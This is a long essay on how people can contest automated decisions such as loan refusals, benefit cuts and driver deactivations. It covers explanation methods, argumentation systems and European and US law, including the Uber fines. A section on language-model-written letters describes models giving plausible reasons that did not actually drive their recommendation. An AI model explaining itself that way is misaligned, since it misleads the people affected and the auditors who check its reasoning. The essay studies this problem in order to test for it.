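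The results are less damaging to explanations if the aim is only to get a review. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that a challenge can start from a conflict with common sense, but they consider such a conflict a weak signal because most models make errors somewhere. An applicant refused because they asked for 38 too little would surely meet Huang and Grote's lower standard for triggering a review.

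LIME's weights would not help Ruth, because the lender's rule is ordinary. They would show that income helps and defaults hurt. Anchors might happen to help, because its rule would be something like "at least one recorded default and an income below $40,000", which includes the false entry and so would alert her to it.

### Evidence that can reverse a decision

The most direct solution is to show Ruth her file. Freiesleben and colleagues treat an incorrect feature value as grounds for reversal if correcting it would change the decision. They recommend telling people what information the deployer used and letting them run the model on other values a limited number of times, which they call "what-if" access. Ruth would enter zero defaults and get a score of 15. She would still have to prove that the default isn't hers, but the lender would have little basis for calling its own rule unreliable.

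What-if access could also spare people a hopeless appeal. Someone with the same wrong answer as Nora but a lower score could see that correcting it would leave the band unchanged. They would then have to dispute the band instead.

Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion through an imagined applicant, Aisha, whose bank rejects her mortgage because her debt-to-income ratio is too high. The cause might be a clerical error, old data or a mistake in the formula for the ratio. A counterfactual about the ratio would reveal the problem, since Aisha can calculate the figure herself, but many counterfactuals are possible and she might not be given that one. Asking her to confirm the record takes less effort and is more reliable. These errors lie outside the model, so studying the model is an indirect way to find them. If the formula is at fault, though, a list of her debts and income would look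 correct, so she would also need to see the ratio the bank calculated.

Freiesleben and colleagues also count "predictive multiplicity", disagreement among models that are equally well supported by the data. Suppose the lender trains 100 models by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point, and all perform about equally well. Sixty-five would refuse an applicant and 35 would approve her. If she deserves approval, 65 models are wrong about her, and if she doesn't, 35 are, so a model picked at random has at least a 35 per cent chance of being wrong about her.

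That is a good reason to review her application, but it doesn't seem enough to reverse the refusal, because it doesn't show which decision is right. Agreement among the models can also be misleading. All 100 might refuse Ruth because they all rely on the same false default. The mathematical result assumes that the recorded features are correct, so a lender that told Ruth the vote was unanimous would falsely reassure her.

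The third kind is "overruling evidence", meaning facts that the model did not use. A student accused of using AI to cheat might produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The accusation may have been reasonable given what the software measured, but unreasonable once someone has read the drafts. Deployers rarely have a model that can weigh any evidence a person might present, so the person has to explain why it matters. Some people will have no such evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of an applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay.

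They offer a proof that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of normatively incorrect decisions. The proof assumes that the decision-maker uses the extra evidence perfectly, which critics of human review doubt. It also works only if the decision threshold is a probability of one half. Suppose a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment and has 100 applicants who each appear to have an 85 per cent chance. It approves them all and can expect 15 defaults. New evidence then shows that half of them have a 78 per cent chance and half a 92 per cent chance. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom 39 would have repaid, and approves the rest, of whom four will default. Its expected errors have risen from 15 to 43, though it may still be better off if defaults cost it much more than lost customers. This problem does not arise in appeals where the lender reopens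 only refusals, because reversing a refusal once the chance of repayment is known to exceed 80 per cent reduces errors on average.

Supporting challenges in this way would cost a lender money, because it would have to train extra models and answer people's submissions, and it could expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues respond that a deployer unable to support challenges should perhaps not automate the decision, and that European data protection law arguably already entitles people to such evidence.

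### Who chooses the explanation

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the deployer normally picks which one to send. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose case led to a discrimination lawsuit over personality tests in hiring. The useful counterfactual for him is that a better test result would have got him an interview. Another might be that more work experience would have got him one. An employer worried about a lawsuit would prefer the second. Huang and Grote borrow the term "explanation hacking" for this kind of selection.

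They argue that Behm should be able to rely on the first counterfactual even if it doesn't describe the smallest change. If someone would have been hired had he been white, it doesn't matter that an extra year of experience would also have been enough. Freiesleben and colleagues, by contrast, consider only inaccurate predictions and set discrimination aside. Their proof that counterfactuals can't justify reversing a decision therefore doesn't apply to a person whose complaint is that the employer used race at all, however accurate its predictions were.

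Checking for discrimination can take many counterfactuals. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Testing each feature separately would miss this. If each protected feature is changed to one alternative, there are seven combinations to test with three features and 1,023 with ten.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to choose the counterfactuals themselves and to test several. Behm could ask what would have happened with a higher test score, and then with a different race, rather than only being told that a doctorate would have got him the job. This resembles the what-if access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. Both proposals limit the number of queries. Huang and Grote explain that unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information from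 it.

A limited number of queries is most useful to people who already know what to ask. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To challenge the prediction, he has to connect his diet, his diagnosis and the probable reason for the prediction. Huang and Grote suggest giving people a case worker who knows the field and has seen earlier disputes. They admit that this makes counterfactual explanations much more expensive than supporters had hoped, and they do not say how much expense is reasonable.

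The two papers also make different assumptions about the deployer's motives. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides ideally want the same thing, since a bank gains by lending to people who will repay. Huang and Grote describe the relationship as adversarial, because an institution can lose trust or money when an error is exposed. Which assumption fits depends on who bears the loss from the mistake. Ruth's lender loses a good customer by refusing her, whereas Nora's agency saves the cost of fourteen hours of care a week until its error is corrected.

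### Building the argument into the system

Some computer scientists would prefer systems that people can argue with to ones that only answer queries. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi et al., 2024) proposes representing decisions as networks of arguments that attack or support one another. It illustrates the need for this with a lender that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. An applicant who took parental leave could learn from LIME, an explanation tool, that the break counted against her. If she could see the lender's rules, she could object to the one that treats parental leave as a gap in employment. If her objection succeeded, the lender could add an exception, which would also help other parents.

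Calculating a result requires a base score for each argument, between 0 and 1, for how convincing it is on its own. The argument's final strength also depends on the arguments that attack or support it. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to calculate this strength. When every link has full weight, one of them, DF-QuAD, subtracts each attacker's strength from 1 and multiplies the results together. It does the same for the supporters. If there are no attackers or no supporters, the product for that group is 1. DF-QuAD then subtracts the supporters' product from the attackers' product to get a balance, *b*. If *b* is negative, the argument's strength is its base score multiplied by (1 + *b*). If *b* is positive, its strength is the base score plus *b* times the distance from the base score to 1.

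Suppose Ruth's lender replaced its formula with such a network and approved any loan whose argument ended with a strength above 0.5. The base scores in this example are invented.

| Argument | Role | Base score | Strength before the challenge | Strength after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender should grant the loan | Decides the case | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Ruth has defaulted before | Attacks the loan | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
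| Ruth has a steady income | Supports the loan | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| The default belongs to someone else | Attacks the claim that Ruth defaulted | 0.9 | – | 0.90 |

Before the challenge, the balance for the loan is (1 − 0.8) − (1 − 0.4) = −0.4, so the loan's strength is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the lender refuses. Ruth then argues that the default is someone else's. The claim that she defaulted falls in strength from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The balance for the loan becomes 0.92 − 0.6 = 0.32, the loan's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.66, and the lender approves.

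Ruth can see where her evidence affects the decision, which neither a counterfactual nor a list of weights would show her. But the result depends on the lender scoring her proof at 0.9. If the lender had scored it at 0.3, the loan's final score would have been 0.42 and she would have lost. Her proof has to score above 0.5 for her to win, and someone at the lender decides that score.

*Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge as a dialogue in which the two sides take turns. A lender might argue that an applicant is over 18 and so can't have a youth loan. She replies that unemployed people under 25 qualify. The lender then points out that her identity card gives her age as 26. The dialogue ends when one side has no strong enough reply. People can appeal to values or norms, point out factual errors, or cite a similar person who got a different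 decision, among other moves, so they can challenge the rule itself as well as mistakes in applying it.

However, an institution that automated the process would have to define in advance which kinds of argument and evidence it accepts. Dignum and colleagues say that people should be able to contest that list too. They also generally rank arguments based on the system's inputs as the strongest, and Ruth's false default is one of those inputs. Their design lets her dispute it as a factual error, but she would be arguing against the kind of claim it generally ranks highest.

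Yin and colleagues take a different approach to contestation. Their algorithm starts from the result someone wants and adjusts the weights on the links between arguments until the network produces it, so the mathematics can easily leave out the question of who is right. They tested it on randomly generated networks of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 networks of each size, and it reached the target every time. The targets were always attainable because the researchers set them midway between the lowest and highest possible results.

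This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's main examples, where the user's taste is the standard. In Ruth's case, the algorithm could get her the loan by reducing the weight of the default's outgoing link to below half. Nobody would have checked whose default it was, and if the lender used the new weight for everyone, people who really had defaulted would find it easier to borrow.

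None of this yet amounts to a working appeals process. Leofante and colleagues acknowledge that combining the parts into a complete system will take considerable engineering. Dignum and colleagues mention a prototype arbitrator but say that their approach still needs empirical validation. The network of arguments also may not be what produced the decision. Yin and colleagues note that some neural networks can be translated into networks of arguments, with each neuron as an argument. Such a translation might help an engineer find a fault, but it would give Ruth little she could contest.

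### Reasons written by a language model

A deployer can also have a language model write the refusal letter, or read the whole file and recommend a decision. Leofante and colleagues suggest that language models could provide explanations in conversation with the person challenging a decision. They also want explanations to be faithful, meaning that each explanation reflects the true reasoning of the model it describes, but they do not test whether a language model's explanations meet that standard. Fluent writing is no evidence of faithfulness, because a language model can produce a plausible reason for a refusal whether or not that reason affected its recommendation.

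An unfaithful letter could mislead Ruth in the same way as the recourse advice. If the model recommended refusing her because of the default but wrote that her income was too low, she would collect payslips and never think to check her credit file.

A deployer or auditor could test for this by changing one fact at a time. They would remove the default from Ruth's file, leave her income unchanged and rerun the model several times, since its output can vary between runs. If it now recommends approval, the letter left out a fact that decided the case. They could also restore the default and raise her income. If the model still recommends refusal, low income was probably not the whole reason. Such tests show which facts the recommendation depends on, but they can't confirm the letter's account of how the model weighed them. Ruth could not run these tests with only the letter, and what-if access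 would help only if her queries went to the model that made the recommendation.

The check is much easier if a separate formula makes the decision and the language model only describes it, because someone can then compare the letter with the calculation. For Ruth, the calculation is 15 for income minus 10 for one default.

Another option is to present the explanation as a network of arguments. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work that used such networks to make language models' judgements about factual claims easier to contest. People could change an argument's base score or add their own arguments. If a fixed formula then calculates the answer from the network, the arguments shown are the ones that determined it. It may still be unclear why the model gave one argument a score of 0.8 and another 0.4.

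A faithful explanation can also give a bad reason. In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a lender might truthfully explain that it considered an applicant's age, but that would not make the refusal lawful. The lender would have to point to an acceptable policy, such as requiring borrowers to finish repaying before they retire. Even a faithful letter to Ruth that cited a sensible policy on defaults would repeat the false entry. To refute the entry, she would need to know which account it came from and the name and date of birth on that account.

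## The legal rights to reasons, review and challenge

Ruth could probably clear up her case in an afternoon if the lender had to tell her which account the default came from. The lender's duty to tell her depends on where she lives, what kind of institution the lender is and, in some countries, how much a human employee did before the letter went out. Statutes and judgments set out what people may demand, but they can't show whether people know about their rights, use them in time or gain anything from them. A Dutch survey covered in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* found that nearly two in five people didn't know they could ask for a human to step in when a computer makes a decision about them.

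### Notice and a hearing

American courts established a strong version of these rights before computers were widely used to make decisions. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City wanted to stop people's welfare payments before offering them a full hearing. The Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of due process required the hearing to come first, because someone with no other income may have nothing to live on while the dispute continues. The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons and let recipients speak in person and question hostile witnesses. An impartial official then had to base the decision on evidence from the hearing and explain it. The Court said written submissions were not enough because most recipients could not realistically make their case on paper.

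Nora's programme would fall under this case law if it were part of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes. Federal Medicaid rules normally require the agency to give at least ten days' notice before a cut, and to continue the services if the person asks for a hearing before the cut takes effect. Lehn Straub's ten days in Nebraska probably came from the notice rule. A letter saying only that the agency has "reviewed her needs" would be poor notice under *Goldberg*.

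The Supreme Court was soon less generous. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing and told courts to weigh three things: what the person stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what that safeguard would cost the government. This test works poorly for automated systems if a court applies it to one person at a time, because paying an expert to examine the software seems excessive when the dispute is about one family's food stamps.

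The legal scholar Danielle Citron answered this in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Her main example was Colorado's benefits system, to which programmers had added more than 900 incorrect rules. She argued that courts should count the benefit to everyone else affected by the same fault, which makes the expert much easier to justify. She also wanted systems to record the rules they applied in each case, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on the computer's output. Without that duty, an officer who trusts the computer can hold a proper hearing and still repeat its answer. The disabled adults in Idaho who challenged their care-budget formula relied on the same guarantee of due process.

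Due process binds governments, so Ruth can't use it against a private lender. If she lives in the United States, she can use older consumer statutes instead. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give the specific main reasons for a refusal, and a lender that took ten points off for a default would struggle to justify omitting the default. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets her see her credit file and dispute an entry, which the credit bureau must then investigate, normally within 30 days. These rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision.

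### What "solely automated" means

European law makes that distinction. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There has to be a decision, so a score that nobody uses doesn't count. The effect has to be serious, like the loss of a benefit or a loan, which excludes most personalised advertising. The hardest word to interpret is "solely". Under EU guidelines that Zwenne (2022) cites in a set of lecture slides, a decision falls outside the article if a human reviews the machine's recommendation and takes other factors into account, but the human's part can't be merely symbolic.

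A deployer may still fully automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the deployer must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the article doesn't list them. Benefits agencies would mostly rely on this exception, so someone like Nora might have to look for her right of review in a national statute. A fully automated decision can use the health data that fills her form only with her explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest.

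Other articles entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. For years scholars argued about whether this meant an explanation of the person's own case or a general description of the system. Metikoš (2023) notes a further dispute over whether the right covers every automated decision or only those within Article 22. In 2021 an Amsterdam court ordered the taxi app Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court had recognised such a right.

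The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled some of this. Its *SCHUFA* judgment (2023) concerned a woman who was refused a bank loan because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its methods but refused to disclose the weights, and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank didn't know how the score worked. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, she would have had no one to ask. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to lend.

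By this reasoning, Nora's score would count as a decision in Europe because the points alone determine her band. It probably wouldn't if an official weighed the score along with other considerations, and outsiders can seldom tell how an agency uses it. The judgment has had practical effects, but slowly. In November 2025, nearly two years after the judgment, a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores, according to PPC Land.

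In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract of about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

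That is a counterfactual explanation, which could leave Ruth with the advice to earn $40,000 and no hint of the false default. The GDPR separately lets her ask for a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected, but she would have to know to ask for both. A court following the judgment's logic should want an explanation that helps her contest the decision, since the Court said this is the right's purpose.

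### SyRI

Unlike those cases, the Dutch case against SyRI ("system risk indication") did not need a person who knew that a company had refused them something. SyRI let the government combine records on people's work, taxes, benefits, debts and housing, run them through a risk model and flag people to investigate for possible fraud. Civil-liberties groups, a trade union federation and two well-known writers sued, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation breached the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

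The court accepted that the state may fight benefit fraud and may use new technology to do it. It objected that nobody could check the system. The government had disclosed neither the risk model nor its indicators, and the law didn't require it to tell people it had flagged them. The court was also concerned that using SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods, as the government had done, might lead the system to link people's incomes or immigrant backgrounds with fraud. The court could not rule this out without seeing the model.

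The ruling removed the legal basis for the whole system, which no individual appeal would have done. But the court did not find that the model was inaccurate, and the judgment gives no figure for how many people were wrongly flagged. The court also left open whether a flag counts as an automated decision under Article 22, given that a flag leads to an investigation and not directly to a penalty. Later Dutch advice is fairly strict on this. According to a document published by the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, storing or sharing the result of a risk selection for other uses without meaningful human intervention will quickly amount to a significant effect, and is then forbidden unless a specific law provides safeguards.

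### The fine on Uber

The largest penalty so far for automated decisions began with complaints from 171 French drivers whose accounts Uber had cut off. They went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, and PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped them request the data behind the decisions. The Ligue filed a collective complaint with the French data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam, so the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation.

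In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority (AP) fined Uber €824,990,000. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarises the decision, which covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. When it detected possible fraud, it temporarily deactivated the driver's account. Low ratings also led to temporary deactivation and, if they persisted, permanent deactivation. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while locked out. The AP found that these were fully automated decisions prohibited by Article 22 of the GDPR, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

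Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the suspected frauds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Both could have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger who wasn't there. The driver was best placed to explain, but nobody asked. "There was no human assessment here," the AP said in a statement quoted in *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026).

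Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding about ratings. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers suspended for suspected fraud, and the AP had published no total of its own when The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* appeared. Neither side had published the full decision by then, so outsiders could not judge whose account of the permanent deactivations was better supported.

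Uber also argues that the AP punished it for practices it had already ended. Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports Uber's statement that it stopped the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the deactivations over ratings in 2022. Uber says that drivers now get human review and can dispute a suspension. The AP agrees that the violations have stopped. The dates are consistent with Uber having changed its system because of the complaint, but they don't rule out other reasons.

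The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, about €44.5 billion. PPC Land calculates that the fine is about 1.85 per cent of that turnover, against a legal maximum of 4 per cent. The drivers' complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for informing drivers poorly, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data to the United States. None of this money compensates the drivers. PersonalData.io is preparing a separate class action to seek compensation for them, six years after they first complained.

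### When a human has looked at the case

In an earlier dispute, Uber had defended itself differently, arguing that people, not software, had made the decision, and the lower court believed it. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports a separate case, in which an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in 2021 to reinstate a group of drivers within a week. That was a default judgment, so nobody had tested Uber's account.

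Four drivers in the contested case appealed. Uber had told each of them that it was permanently closing their account because of fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, the law firm BDK Advokati's account of the appeal, Uber said that software applying dozens of rules had flagged the drivers and that two members of its risk team had then made the decision. Its internal protocols required these employees to consider facts beyond the software's output. If the process had worked as Uber described, Article 22 would not have applied.

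In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in the cases of three of the four drivers. Uber could not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. In the messages that closed their accounts, Uber did not tell them what they had done. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the reasoning, notes that the risk team worked in Kraków and that Uber had not shown the team's role to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved in that case. This driver had received details of the alleged fraud and had spoken to someone at Uber before the deactivation.

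The court wanted evidence that an employee had done something that could have changed the result, so an employee's name in the file was not enough. The best evidence available was a conversation with the driver. Because someone had spoken to the fourth driver, that driver lost their rights under Article 22, including the right to contest the decision, even if the person they spoke to had got everything wrong.

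The fine rests on a simpler finding than the 2023 judgment, since the AP found no human assessment at all. But the AP applies the same standard to companies that do employ reviewers. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq, the AP holds that human review must be effective and capable of altering the outcome. In its 2025 draft guidance for consultation, the AP added that reviewers must actually overrule the algorithm when the case calls for it. An agency whose reviewers had agreed with the tool in 10,000 out of 10,000 cases would have to explain why, even if they had the formal power to overrule it.

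The next dispute may be over how small a decision can be and still fall under Article 22. In 2026, a foundation called WIE International brought a collective claim against Uber (Rechtspraak, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*). The foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 each time its software sets a driver's pay for a trip or chooses which driver gets it. One fare hardly affects a driver significantly, but a year of fares makes up the driver's income. If the foundation wins, Uber would need to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay, because it is hard to see how a human could review each decision.

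### Newer laws

Legislators have mostly kept the idea of Article 22 while changing what triggers it and what people get.

| Law | When it applies | What the person may demand | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A deployer bases a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a high-risk AI system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on the Act's general timetable, but see below |
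| EU Platform Work Directive | An automated system makes or supports a decision about a platform worker | An explanation, written reasons for the most serious decisions, and a review with a reply within two weeks | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision involves no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest | In force |
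| South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act, section 71 | A decision with legal or substantial effects rests solely on automated profiling | A chance to respond, and enough information about the logic to do so | In force |
| California's automated-decision regulations | Technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions on credit, housing, education, work or health care | Notice in advance, information about the logic and outcome, and an opt-out or, in many cases, a human appeal instead | 1 January 2027 for businesses already using such technology |

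The AI Act and the Platform Work Directive drop the word "solely". Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person makes based on the system's output, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. Article 86 provides only an explanation, however. Nora would learn what part the score had played, but she would need another law to get a review. The article applies only to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include public benefits, credit scoring, hiring and education, and only where other EU law doesn't already give people the same right.

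Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products in each country. The complainant doesn't have to be the person affected, so a disability group could file on Nora's behalf or on its own. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but the article doesn't oblige it to decide her case or give her anything.

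In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which delayed the requirements for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter, so on the Act's general timetable both have applied since 2 August 2026. The date seems less certain for Article 86 than for Article 85, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems and the rules that classify them are in the chapter affected by the delay. A deployer could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation until December 2027. Anyone who needs reasons before then would be safer relying on the GDPR as well.

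The Platform Work Directive goes furthest, though only for people who work through apps. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If a review finds that a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks or, where it can't, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing the automated system or no longer using it. This last duty, which is rare in this field, links one person's successful challenge to fixing the rule itself, the step that Nora's agency skipped. How well it works will depend on 27 national laws and on whether anyone checks that platforms make the fixes.

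Britain has moved the other way. Its 2025 Act generally lets organisations automate significant decisions based on their own legitimate interests if they offer the safeguards in the table, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain. A company can let the software act first, but it has to tell people and let them complain to a human afterwards.

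The European Commission wants to loosen the GDPR too. In November 2025 it proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, instead of an individual right. Today, a company that claims automation is "necessary" for a contract can expect to be asked why an employee couldn't make the decision. The proposal would make clear that the company may automate the decision even when a human could have made it.

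South Africa's section 71 requires a deployer to give people enough information about the logic of a decision to let them make representations. Longer laws lack this useful test, which judges the information by its purpose. A letter that left Ruth unable to argue back would fail it even if every word were true. Applicants for social grants in South Africa have also gone to court over automated checks. Nairametrics reports that section 37 of Nigeria's 2023 data protection law similarly requires safeguards that let people obtain human intervention, express their views and contest the decision.

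The United States has no general federal equivalent. California's regulations count a human as involved in a decision only if that person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations apply to larger businesses but not to public agencies, so they would not help Nora. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have given people reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then moved to replace it with a narrower law that would start in January 2027. The 2024 text is therefore not a reliable guide to people's rights in Colorado.

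### Getting the evidence

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't get the evidence, and deployers often refuse to release it, saying it contains trade secrets. American courts have divided over this. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consider a secret risk score when sentencing a man, partly because he could check the answers used to produce it, but required a written warning about the score's limits. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas considered a private company's secret formula that Houston's school district had used to evaluate teachers, who had no way to check their own scores. The judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed and noted that a court could let the company keep its formula secret while barring the district from firing anyone because of it.

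That solution works for a public employer with other ways of judging its staff, but it would be less use to Ruth, who wants the loan. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company that claims a trade secret must instead show the material to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. No EU country can rule that trade secrets always override access. This stops companies from deciding for themselves what stays secret, but Ruth may still be shown only part of her file. She is the only person who knows that the default isn't hers, and she may never see the entry. A sensible authority would treat a person's own data differently from the model's weights, because the weights can give away a lot about the model and the data rarely can.

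Uber used the same defence in Amsterdam, arguing that revealing how it detected fraud would help fraudsters and competitors. The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown why this justified refusing to disclose anything. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* treats the rejection of the trade-secret argument as one of the ruling's main points. Uber's worry about fraud had some basis, since a driver who knew that the software looked for detours over two kilometres could take one of 1.9. But telling a driver which trip on which day looked suspicious reveals far less, and an innocent driver needs that information.

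Drivers who win such an order may still not receive the evidence. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers. The penalty was €584,000, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by the drivers' union ADCU. The order had required Uber to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight, in enough detail for the drivers to understand their dismissals. Few drivers could have pursued the matter this far without a union.

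The burden of proof can matter even more than access to information. The three drivers in Amsterdam could never have proved that two people in Kraków had barely looked at their files. They won because the court expected Uber to show what its reviewers had done. The GDPR supports this by making organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. This requirement is close to the position in *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* that the operator should have to show a decision was fair. But it covers only whether the process was lawful, so Uber didn't have to prove that the drivers had committed fraud.

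In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care unless the company proved otherwise. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. A revised law on defective products, which member states must adopt by December 2026, gives courts similar powers and covers software, but it compensates people only for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a wrongly refused loan or a cut in care hours. The Platform Work Directive lets courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information, so a courier may soon have better access to evidence than a benefit claimant.

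A presumption against deployers that withhold evidence seems fair where they hold all the records, and it does little harm to an honest deployer that keeps good records. It would be harsher on a small charity that bought a tool from a vendor and never received the records. The law could require buyers to demand the records in their contracts, though a small buyer may not have the bargaining power to get them.

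### How strict the rules should be

People who want looser rules have a reasonable case. Human review is slow and expensive, which makes loans more expensive or waits for benefits longer for everyone. Some decisions have to come before review, such as blocking a stolen account that is taking fares. The Psyche essay claims that human reviewers tend to make a simple algorithm's results worse. If that is true, the law would be requiring companies to pay for review that adds mistakes. The "solely automated" test also gives companies a reason to add just enough human involvement to escape Article 22, which costs money and may help nobody.

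The other side would reply that a wrongly blocked driver starts losing income at once, while the company loses little by waiting a few hours for someone to review the case. A right to complain afterwards helps only people who know about it and have the energy to use it. Regulators can't make up for this, because they rarely punish anyone. According to figures in PPC Land, 0.03 per cent of Dutch data protection cases between 2018 and 2023 led to fines, and nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced across Europe has been annulled or is being challenged.

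A hypothetical platform illustrates the difference between checking every case in advance and reviewing only those where someone complains. Its software flags 10,000 drivers' accounts for fraud in a year, 1,000 of them wrongly. Reviewers clear 60 per cent of the innocent drivers whose cases they see, but also 5 per cent of the guilty ones. If they check every case before the platform blocks anyone, they clear 600 innocent drivers and 450 fraudsters. That leaves 850 errors, compared with 1,000 if the software acts alone. Suppose instead that the platform blocks everyone first, and that 300 innocent and 900 guilty drivers complain. At the same clearance rates, reviewers restore the accounts of 180 innocent drivers and 45 fraudsters, leaving 865 errors.

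The two systems make almost the same number of errors, and review on request needs only 1,200 reviews, compared with 10,000 for checking every case in advance. But review on request leaves 820 innocent drivers without work, compared with 400 under the advance check. Someone who cares mainly about cost or fraud would choose review on request, while someone who thinks blocking an honest driver is much worse than missing a dishonest one would choose the advance check. The comparison also depends a good deal on the invented figures. If reviewers cleared only 30 per cent of innocent drivers, checking every case would produce 1,150 errors, more than the software makes alone. Experiments have tested how well real reviewers do.

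A rule between these two could let a platform suspend a driver suspected of fraud at once, but require it to have someone phone the driver within a day and to pay for lost time if the suspicion was wrong. Non-urgent decisions, such as closing an account over months of low ratings, could be left to a human from the start. The case for looser rules is strongest for fraud suspensions that last an hour. It seems weaker for permanent closures, since Uber would probably have lost little by having someone look at 126 files before closing the accounts.

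## Experiments on explanations, appeals and human review

If Ruth's lender rewrites its refusal letter and she finds it clear and considerate, she may feel fairly treated but still believe that her income was the problem, while the false default stays on her file. Feeling fairly treated, understanding the decision and getting an error corrected are separate outcomes. Experimenters can measure all three by randomly giving similar people different letters and comparing the results, but many have measured only how fair the decision feels.

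### What makes a refusal feel fair

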